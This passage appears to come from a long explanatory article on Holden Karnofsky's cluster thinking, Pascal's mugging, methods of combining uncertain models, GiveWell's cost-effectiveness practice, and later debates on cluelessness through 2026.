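Karnofsky thought donors could make the same mistake. Someone might hear that a charity could save 10⁵⁰ lives and have no idea how likely this is. They think it would be overconfident to give it a probability below one in a million, so they conclude that a donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives on average. This makes them certain that the charity is better than any other, even though they started out not knowing how likely the claim was. A minimum probability of one in a million is also inconsistent, because two million mutually exclusive claims would then have a total probability of at least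 200%.

In Karnofsky's model, the donor is so unsure about the one-in-a-million guess that a better estimate could fall almost anywhere between zero and 10⁴⁹ lives. An estimate this vague barely changes what they already believe about charities. They can refuse the stranger for the same reason, without deciding that the promise has an infinitesimal chance of being true.

Another common solution is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth. Karnofsky thought such a limit might be right, but it would not explain why the reliability of the probability matters so much. He would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, since that saves an expected ten lives per dollar, but he would refuse to pay a stranger who only claimed to offer the same thing.

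This defence works only if the donor becomes more uncertain as fast as the stranger raises the promise. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a mugger who is harder to dismiss. He asks for a pint in a pub and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic but tiny probabilities that everyday actions affect it. Karnofsky could answer that nobody knows those probabilities well enough, but if someone did establish them, his rule would require him to buy the drink.

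### Alice's $1,000 investment

In *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014), Karnofsky applied the method to an imaginary investor called Alice. Her friend Bob wants to build a smartphone operating system and is selling 10% of his company for $10,000. Alice is considering investing $1,000 and estimates the investment's value in three ways.

| Alice's model | Value of her $1,000 after five years | Range she finds plausible |
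|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 10,000 chance that the company is worth $20 billion | $20,000 | $20 to $20 million |
| The record of similar investors | $1,454 | $145 to $14,547 |
| The opinions of two friends | $500 | $50 to $5,000 |

Combining the three gives a median of about $960, slightly less than she would invest. When Karnofsky raised the first model's estimate to $10⁵⁰ and also made it far more uncertain, the median fell to $896. When he instead made the model more robust, so that Alice was 80% sure the investment was worth at least $10,000, the median rose to $6,569. He concluded that the model's robustness mattered more than the size of its estimate.

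Cotton-Barratt objected in the comments on GiveWell's essay that the example presented medians as if they were expected values. An expected value is a mean, and a few enormous values can pull a distribution's mean far above its median, or middle value. Karnofsky agreed that the page needed a disclaimer, added one, and published the means.

| Case | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | $961 | $5,289 |
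| First model far more optimistic and uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| First model more robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt replied that the wildly optimistic version had lowered the median but more than doubled the mean. He appears to have matched the means to the wrong cases, probably because Karnofsky listed them in a different order from the worked example. The medians show which mean belongs to which case, and the mean for the wildly optimistic version is almost the same as in the original. Karnofsky's conclusion about robustness therefore also holds for the means.

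Judged by the medians, Alice would lose money unless the first model were robust, but judged by the means, she should invest, because her $1,000 would be worth more than $5,000 in all three cases. The means are hard to believe, however. Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, who designed the distributions, had deliberately made extreme values quite likely, so that nobody could say the result depended on ruling them out. The first model therefore had a mean of $156 billion, more than seven times what Alice thought the whole company might be worth. The example illustrates how robustness works in the model, but it isn't a sound basis for advising someone like Alice.

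### Combining models that overlap

Alice's distributions are not bell curves, so Karnofsky and Steinhardt could not use the simple formula. Instead, they took a geometric mean. For each possible value of the investment, they multiplied the probability densities from the three models, took the cube root, and rescaled the results so that the total probability was 1.

Their reason was that new evidence should lead to the same answer whether Alice updates each model before combining them or combines them and then updates the result. If she simply multiplied the densities after updating all three models, she would count the new evidence three times. Karnofsky wrote that the geometric mean was the only method that met this condition and treated all the models alike.

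Cotton-Barratt asked for a proof. Steinhardt cited *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986), which identifies the methods of combining experts' opinions that pass the test and shows when the result is a geometric average. Steinhardt said the supplement's claim was true except in some very degenerate cases. Cotton-Barratt answered that the theorem assumes the method of combining opinions doesn't change when new evidence arrives. That assumption may suit a panel of experts, but if one model predicts the evidence better than the others, Alice has good reason to give it more weight afterwards.

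Cotton-Barratt also found an error in the supplement, which stated that a sufficiently vague model has almost no effect on the result. That is true if one multiplies the two models' densities, but not if one takes their geometric mean. In that case, a nearly flat distribution leaves roughly the square root of the other density, which makes extreme values more likely. A bell curve becomes wider but keeps the same centre, while the mean of a distribution with a heavier tail can rise by any amount. Steinhardt agreed, explaining that they had originally multiplied the densities and forgotten to revise the passage. Karnofsky thought the geometric mean still had most of the properties he wanted. The error weakens his answer to Pascal's mugging, which relied on vague claims having almost no effect even when extreme values are fairly likely.

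Multiplying the densities avoids this problem but requires the models to be independent, and perspectives on a charity often overlap. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of adding a slight variation of an existing model. If one model gives 10 and an equally uncertain one gives 40, the simple formula gives 25. Adding a near copy of the first model lowers the answer to 20, although the donor has learned almost nothing. Karnofsky agreed that ignoring such overlap exaggerates how much robustness each additional model adds.

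In October, a reader named Colin Rust pointed out that the formula does not need bell curves. Weights of 1/uᵢ² give the most precise weighted average for any distributions with finite variance, if the errors are uncorrelated. Rust supplied a more general formula that also uses the covariance of each pair of models, which measures how much their errors move together. Karnofsky added a note about it to the supplement on 10 October. With the general formula, the near copy would leave the answer close to 25.

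To use Rust's formula, a donor would have to estimate how closely the errors in, say, expert opinion and a charity's track record are related. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to do this. Karnofsky called the model very poorly suited to making actual decisions. In its 2023 *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell relied mainly on sceptical adjustments to the inputs of its calculations.

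### When two confident models disagree

Beckstead tested the formula on a case with little uncertainty. In one model an action's value is 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and in another it is 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives about 1,089. Beckstead thought the answer should depend mostly on the second model, because under that model the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. If the two uncertainties were swapped, the formula would give about 9,900, and he saw no justification for such a large difference.

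Karnofsky defended the answer of 1,089 by arguing that the estimate of 1,000 was much less uncertain than the other. He thought the answer looked strange only because the two distributions hardly overlap. But 1,089 is almost nine standard deviations from one estimate and 89 from the other, so it is practically impossible under both models. Cotton-Barratt, like Yudkowsky before him, concluded that when two models conflict this much, one of them must be badly wrong.

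*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of research on handling conflicts between sources of information with distributions that make extreme errors more likely than a bell curve does. With these distributions, as the conflict between two sources grows, one typically dominates the result and the other is wholly or partly rejected. This could support Karnofsky's limit better than his own formula does, because a speculative estimate could lose its influence by being too far from everything else. But the analyst has to decide which source is more prone to extreme errors. If donors thought their general experience of charities was more prone to them than the speculative estimate, they would reject that experience and keep the estimate.

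Beckstead also asked why Karnofsky did not average the models' values, weighting each by its probability of being correct. This would remove the limit. If the donor in the earlier example thought the calculation of 1,000,000 had a 1% chance of being correct, the average would be about 10,000, a thousand times the value from general experience. Karnofsky agreed that this was the right method when exactly one model is correct, but he thought perspectives were usually different ways of reasoning about the same question, and that several could be partly right.

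Cotton-Barratt pointed out that neither description is accurate, because no model is entirely correct and no two are entirely independent. Karnofsky's description fits expert opinion and track records, since both can be useful evidence about the same charity. It fits the mugger's promise less well, because the promise is either true or false. A donor who averages by probability must either pay the mugger or give the promise a probability small enough to justify refusing, which Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

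### A universe 10²² times larger

Robert Wiblin objected to the limit itself. In his example, a cluster thinker who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system compares a charity that promotes space colonization with one that helps people today. The space charity still gets the maximum score of five for its possible impact, but loses on the other criteria. Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, so the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. The decision stays the same because the space charity already has the maximum score.

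Karnofsky did not think this was necessarily a mistake, and referred Wiblin to the supplement. The formula gives an even odder result. Suppose the donor's general experience again gives 10, with an uncertainty of 5, and a calculation for the space charity gives 100, with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is about 10.2. If the discovery makes success 10²² times as valuable, it multiplies both the calculation's result and its uncertainty by 10²². The combined estimate then falls to 10, so the donor values the space charity slightly less even though it does far more good whenever it succeeds.

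This happens because the donor's general view of charities has not changed. Someone who learned that the universe was vastly larger might also decide that charities could differ in value much more than they had thought. They would then be less sure of the figure of 10 and give the calculation more weight. Karnofsky's model allows this revision but does not require it, and without the revision his limit makes donors ignore a well-established discovery along with the speculation.

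Wiblin also suspected that cluster thinking improves the median result of people's decisions but may lower the average. For example, a cautious rule might do better by 1 unit in 99 decisions out of 100 and worse by 1,000 units in the other. People who followed it would nearly always be glad they had, but they would lose about 9 units per decision on average. Wiblin expected cluster thinking to fail when the most was at stake, so he wanted more use of sequence thinking, though he accepted that sequence thinkers can become fanatical.

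Karnofsky disagreed and pointed to his examples of drunkenness and harmful means, in which following an extreme argument seems plainly irrational. Those examples show that extreme arguments can lead to disaster, which would also lower the average. Whether cluster thinking lowers it more depends on how often such arguments are right, which neither of them had evidence about.

### The opera charity and the nuclear meltdown

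Beckstead objected that the essay seemed to weigh perspectives by their certainty and ignore their importance. He imagined a choice between one option that would be weird, rude and against company policy and another that might cause a nuclear meltdown. The meltdown may be much less certain than the rudeness, but the risk of it should still decide the choice.

He similarly worried that a transparent opera charity with excellent staff and plenty of room for more funding might beat a vaccination charity that is only average in those respects. If GiveWell scored each charity from 1 to 5 on four criteria and added the scores, the opera charity could total 16, with 1 for the value of its work and 5 for each of the other criteria. The vaccination charity could total 14, with 5 for the value of its work and 3 for each of the others.

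Karnofsky's restatement, that certainty only limits a perspective's weight, answers the opera example. The benefits of vaccination are large and well established, so they can outweigh good management. The restatement answers the meltdown example only if the danger is at least moderately certain. If someone can merely imagine how a meltdown might happen, the limit could still keep that danger from deciding the matter.

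The restatement does not help with Wiblin's example, because the case for space colonization remains too uncertain to count for much, however large the universe is. Karnofsky also did not say how certain an argument must be before its importance can count fully, so two people could accept his rule and still disagree about the meltdown.

### Preventing human extinction

Karnofsky denied in the supplement that his model ruled out donations to prevent human extinction. He thought donors should avoid charities with weak arguments, but someone who knew the people and the issues well could be justified in supporting a charity with a very small chance of success. He also favored precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, even without precise estimates. At the request of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risk from advanced AI, he added that the institute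 considered the probability of that risk high.

Shulman had raised a related problem in 2011, in another comment on GiveWell's follow-up. For a few million dollars a year, astronomers had found and tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction. If humanity has a long and populous future, this was an extraordinarily effective use of money. Someone who believes no charity can be that effective must conclude that humanity has no such future. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and thought it absurd to predict humanity's fate from beliefs about charity.

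The supplement distinguishes between an action's expected value and its outcome. Among a hundred investments by a naive investor, several may make enormous gains even though each was a bad bet. Similarly, Karnofsky could expect some charities to achieve extraordinary things while doubting that a donor could identify them in advance. This does not fully answer Shulman, because a well-informed donor could have known beforehand that tracking asteroids was worthwhile. Karnofsky's better reply is that his conclusions do not require the prior to be a bell curve, so a donor can start from one that allows for such charities.

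He applied the limit to a real argument in *The moral value of the far future*, which GiveWell published in July 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that space colonization would allow so many people to live that even the possibility of it outweighs every other moral concern. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in the reasoning and gave it some weight, but he refused to let it dominate his decisions because it relied on speculative predictions about the distant future. He still considered the reduction of global catastrophic risks a promising cause, partly because many of those risks seemed to have few philanthropists working on them.

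He also thought that people who did clear, immediate good had a better record of improving the far future than people who planned for it, and gave the steam engine as an example. Hanson objected in the comments that donors could help future people just by saving money for them, which seemed to him a very robust plan. Karnofsky replied that he would find it very hard to set conditions today that would make people spend the money well more than a hundred years from now. Both men judged the plan by its robustness, and the supplement gives no method for measuring uᵢ that could settle their disagreement.

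## GiveWell's later practice and newer criticism, 2016 to 2026

By 2016, Karnofsky was helping the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs, decide how to divide its money between causes. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he compared bednets with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life were 25% better for two years, a dollar would buy the equivalent of 100 hen-years of life.

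A donor who valued a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's would conclude that the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good. A donor who valued the hen's year 1% as much would still conclude that they did 100 times as much good, and one who gave it no value would think the campaigns worthless.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Some people argued for concentrating on the far future even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the work would be so valuable if those arguments were right. Karnofsky described his own uncertainty as "probably something along the lines of cluster thinking", and tended to regard the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value. Open Philanthropy therefore put substantial resources behind each one.

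The argument for dividing the money depends heavily on that step. Karnofsky guessed that for many causes, ten times as much funding would achieve only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and an equal share of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending everything on the best achieves 10 units, and dividing the money equally achieves 14. At the same rate of diminishing returns, though, concentrating the money does more good once the best worldview is over nine times as good as each of the others. A 10,000-fold difference is far beyond that point, so diminishing returns support diversification only if something else has already reduced the gap, as cluster thinking did for Karnofsky.

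He also gave an argument that needs no common scale. People with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would be rich, that whoever got most of the money would support everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain far more by theirs. Splitting money this way lets a large funder avoid the single choice the 2014 essay was about. Karnofsky did not recommend splitting to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, so a small donor who thinks in clusters still has to choose.

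Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, relies mainly on this second kind of reasoning. Its *Worldview Diversification* page presents the lack of a shared scale as the most compelling case for dividing money, and the organisation generally funds worldviews according to how credible it finds each one overall. As in cluster thinking, one enormous estimate cannot decide how the money is divided, but for a different reason. The essay limits the estimate's influence because it might be wrong, while Coefficient Giving doubts that the estimate can be compared with the others at all.

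In *Hits-Based Giving*, which Open Philanthropy published in April 2016, Karnofsky moved further from the 2014 essay. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough, and cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution. He rejected several principles that he considered sound for many other decisions, including requiring strong evidence and deferring to experts or conventional wisdom. In the 2014 essay, these outside views led the cluster thinker to choose vaccination over space colonization.

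Karnofsky kept a weaker check. He thought it a bad sign if no experts agreed with a funder, and he wanted staff to understand a cause deeply before they backed an unpopular idea. On its current page about the same approach, *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk projects. In 2014, Karnofsky had also assumed that errors tend towards optimism.

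### GiveWell and the optimizer's curse

GiveWell continued to rank charities largely by cost-effectiveness. Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, argued that this exposed it to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high by chance. Suppose ten programmes each do 10 times as much good as giving the same money to poor households in cash, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will average about 14.6. Programmes with the noisiest estimates are the most likely to rank first by mistake.

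Haber proposed that GiveWell assign each uncertain input a range of values and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. GiveWell would then rank programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. A programme with a best guess of 18 and a 20th percentile of 6 would rank below one with a best guess of 12 and a 20th percentile of 9.

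In its December 2023 paper on uncertainty, GiveWell took the problem seriously but refused to rank programmes by the 20th percentile. It thought it had already removed most of the luck from its estimates by lowering doubtful inputs. For example, a long-term trial had found that deworming children raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell cut this figure by 87%, to 1.3%, because no other study had replicated it and it looked implausibly large beside the modest effects on schooling. By contrast, GiveWell took the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine almost at face value, because several good trials had given fairly consistent results. Ranking by the 20th percentile would have penalized deworming a second time for doubts already in the model.

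GiveWell also considered entering the raw figures and adjusting only the final result, which is closer to what Karnofsky had recommended in 2011. Its staff thought they could better judge how much deworming might raise someone's income than how cost-effective a whole deworming programme might be. A single adjustment at the end would also leave them without a best guess about income and make them more likely to overlook mistakes in individual inputs.

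This method works only if the staff question every input, and GiveWell found that they had not. They had cut the estimated effect of bednets by 59% in Chad, where mosquitoes seemed resistant to insecticide, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. These figures were averages of test results that, in many countries, ranged from 0% to 100%. The staff had also assumed that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. Yet a trial in India had found that the rotavirus vaccine reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

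Careful inputs can still leave a wide range of results, as GiveWell's simplified model of a bednet programme in Uganda illustrates.

| Part of the model | 25th percentile | Best guess | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $18 | $22 | $30 |
| Years of effective protection | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Young children's death rate from malaria | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Reduction in malaria-related deaths from nets | 45% | 51% | 58% |
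| Extra benefit from higher income later in life | 37% | 71% | 102% |
| Value compared with cash transfers | 7 times | 18 times | 27 times |

The percentiles are the staff's own judgements, and they imply a 50% chance that the true value is below 7 or above 27. GiveWell planned to estimate such ranges more routinely but to keep ranking programmes by its best guesses.

### One model and several perspectives

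Discounting each input is sequence thinking in the essay's terms, because every doubt becomes a multiplier inside one model. GiveWell recognized that lowering inputs could not correct a model that left out an important benefit. Using the 20th percentile of a simulation could not correct it either, because the simulation would leave out the same benefit.

GiveWell therefore also asked what trusted experts thought of a programme, whether the explanation of how it worked was convincing, and whether the charity had good managers and a good track record. It did not always convert the answers into the units of its cost-effectiveness estimates. This part of its method is cluster thinking, and GiveWell wrote that its earlier arguments for cluster thinking "still ring true". Its staff had also spoken to people who made similar decisions in finance and philanthropy, none of whom would rely entirely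 on a quantitative model.

However, GiveWell still called cost-effectiveness its most important perspective, and it had no settled view of how much the others should count. The essay's rule would limit the weight of the Uganda estimate according to how robust it was. GiveWell also relied on such estimates because it considered quantitative models the most transparent way to compare programmes and make difficult trade-offs. Karnofsky had valued calculations for similar reasons in 2014, but mainly as an aid to discussion. As of December 2023, they played a larger part in GiveWell's decisions than his essay suggests they should.

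GiveWell also lets its perspectives influence one another. If the model's estimate is 20 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers for one programme and 10 times for another, and staff find the gap hard to believe, GiveWell wants them to identify which inputs cause it, then reconsider both those inputs and their intuition until the model and intuition roughly agree. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt had asked for this kind of check. But once intuition has shaped the inputs, its agreement with the model is weaker evidence than if the two were independent. GiveWell admitted that it could not prove its adjustments were improvements, since nobody can observe the true effect of deworming on income.

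### DiGiovanni's criticism

In June 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of essays on what he calls unawareness, which covers both unknown unknowns and possibilities that people can picture only vaguely. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument in three steps. To prefer an action on impartial altruistic grounds, a person must in some sense expect it to have better total consequences for everyone, however distant. If they understand those consequences too vaguely, they have no basis for expecting one action to be better than another, or equal to it. He argues that our understanding is that vague, and that impartial altruism therefore cannot guide our choices, though values such as honesty and compassion still can.

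The 2025 essays discuss cluster thinking in a short appendix. DiGiovanni accepted that someone could agree with his criticism and still prefer cluster thinking to sequence thinking, but he denied that cluster thinking shows which action has better total consequences. A person who ranks models by robustness learns which one is least likely to have left out something important. They still have to compare the actions under that model, which may leave out most of what matters.

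Another of his examples shows that a comparison can fail even when the probabilities are known. Suppose an action moves 10 percentage points of probability from a bad outcome to a good one, and 1 point from the bad outcome to a terrible one. The action does more harm than good if the gap between bad and terrible is more than ten times the gap between good and bad. Someone who can picture the three outcomes only vaguely cannot tell whether the gap is that large.

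DiGiovanni also doubted that rules that had worked in familiar cases would work for far-future effects. Brian Tomasik had suggested that an altruist in 1800 could have done well by promoting peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom, and that these might still be among the best options today. DiGiovanni replied that we can explain why these helped people over the next two centuries, because social and economic forces and human biology largely determined the results. Quite different mechanisms might determine the welfare of all sentient beings over the whole future. He noted that the stability that benefited people may also have helped factory farming grow.

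This is a serious objection to Karnofsky's claim that outside views predict unforeseen effects, but a much weaker one to choosing between bednet programmes by the deaths they prevent in the next few years. A donor choosing this way has evidence about those deaths, but cannot assume that the chosen programme is also better for the far future.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen had already defended rules of thumb for people in this position. They accepted that everyday decisions could greatly affect the distant future in ways we cannot predict. But they distinguished choosing the right action from deciding in a reasonable way, and argued that heuristics are often rational ways for clueless people to decide. DiGiovanni answers that a heuristic's recommendation does not justify an impartial preference unless there is reason to think the heuristic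 tracks total consequences. Someone who claims only to be deciding reasonably can accept this. Karnofsky made the stronger claim that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, so he would need the evidence DiGiovanni asks for.

### Replies in 2026

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. They saw some promise in the winning entries but did not significantly change their minds.

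*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an August 2026 post that missed the competition's deadline, contains the reply closest to Karnofsky's own argument. It proposes that an action's visible, short-term value tends to predict its long-term value, though with many exceptions. For instance, it says it would be strange to think nuclear war as likely to turn out well in the long run as badly. A commenter asked why anyone should trust that judgement over the opposite guess of someone who had weighed the same considerations, and added that the principle could count in favour of human extinction, because humans do enormous visible harm to farmed animals. The author answered that a sceptic can ask the same question about any belief, even trust in past experience, and that every answer depends on disputable judgements. The commenter replied that evolution had corrected people's judgements about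 jumping off cliffs, but nothing similar had corrected their judgements about the entire future. The author's answer supports treating the principle as a permissible starting point, but it doesn't show that a donor should give it much weight.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, criticized the rule DiGiovanni uses to compare actions. Under it, a person who cannot settle on one set of probabilities keeps many, and prefers an action only if all the sets support it. A single set that does not support the action can therefore prevent any preference, whereas a cluster thinker would limit that set's influence. Vinding suggested degrees of preference instead. In one version, described in the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, a person calculates the degree by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value by half the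 ranges' combined width.

If action A's expected value lies between −1 and 9 and action B's between −2 and 2, the midpoints are 4 and 0 and the half-widths are 5 and 2. The result is (4 − 0)/(5 + 2), or about 0.57 in favour of A. But adding one far-fetched model that put A's value at minus a million would change the result to almost −1, strongly favouring B. The formula stops a single model from blocking a preference that the others support, but it doesn't sandbox that model by limiting its influence. Clifton also thought the limits of such ranges were too unclear for the method to give much guidance.

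The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people can rule out some actions without settling on one set of probabilities. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one model and nothing under another, action B is the reverse, and action C is worth 4 under both. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both models, so it is better than C. A cluster thinker could easily choose C as a safe compromise. A large funder could do better by dividing its money between A and B, if returns did not diminish too quickly. Clifton objected that an action can be the best under one model and terrible under another, so being the best under one model is weak support for choosing it.

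In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) treated unawareness as a lack of time to work out the implications of what one already knows. Under this model, people can estimate how much they are still missing and keep thinking until that estimate is small enough. This could help them judge whether a conclusion would survive more thought, which is one part of robustness, but not whether it would survive facts they have never encountered.

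Pandori (2026) posted *The Learning Trap*, which reports simulations that the AI model Claude Fable 5 designed and wrote up. In one, a simulated agent could stay in a familiar setting worth 1 unit per step or enter an unfamiliar one, which would either be worth 2 per step or cause a single loss of 50. With 10 steps left, entering was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 84%, but with 500 steps left, a 9% chance was enough. This supports Karnofsky's view that people should sometimes bet on uncertain ideas to learn. But when the agents received no feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows how much time is left, and that discovering some new considerations does not mean discovering all those that could reverse a decision.

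### A dispute over AI policy

Some people use the distinction more loosely than Karnofsky did. A forum user called tlevin disagreed with people at an effective altruism conference who doubted that a particular policy or technical success in AI would matter unless a second, harder one followed. tlevin thought the first could matter a great deal even without the second, and described the disagreement as something like cluster thinking versus sequence thinking. Another user objected that a sequence thinker could include that possibility in the model. After a reply that such models often have too few causal links, the objector worried that the definition was drifting. The objector was right by Karnofsky's definitions, because a person can add the missing link and still decide by a single model.
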